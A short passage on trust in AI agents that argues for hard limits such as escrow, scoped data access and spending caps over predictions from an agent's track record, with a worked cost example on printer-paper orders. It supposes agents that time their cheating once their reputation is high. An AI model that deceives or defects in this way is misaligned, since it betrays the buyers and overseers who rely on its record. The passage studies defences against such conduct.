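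Limits on an agent should replace predictions from its record when the required success rate is higher than any realistic record could support, or when the other side can choose when to cheat. In the second case, a longer good record doesn't necessarily help. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) derives conditions under which the temptation to cheat grows with an agent's reputation, even if getting caught resets that reputation to a fixed starting level.

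The limit has to suit the kind of harm. Payment on delivery protects the buyer's money, but it can't undo a leak of confidential files, so the buyer should give the supplier's agent access only to what the order requires. Lin and colleagues apply the same principle to the buyer's own agent, which should be able to spend only up to an authorised amount.

Limits also cost money. After forty clean orders, the estimated failure rate is about 2.4 per cent, so the expected loss on another $100 order of printer paper is about $2.40. Paying $20 for escrow on that order would waste money.
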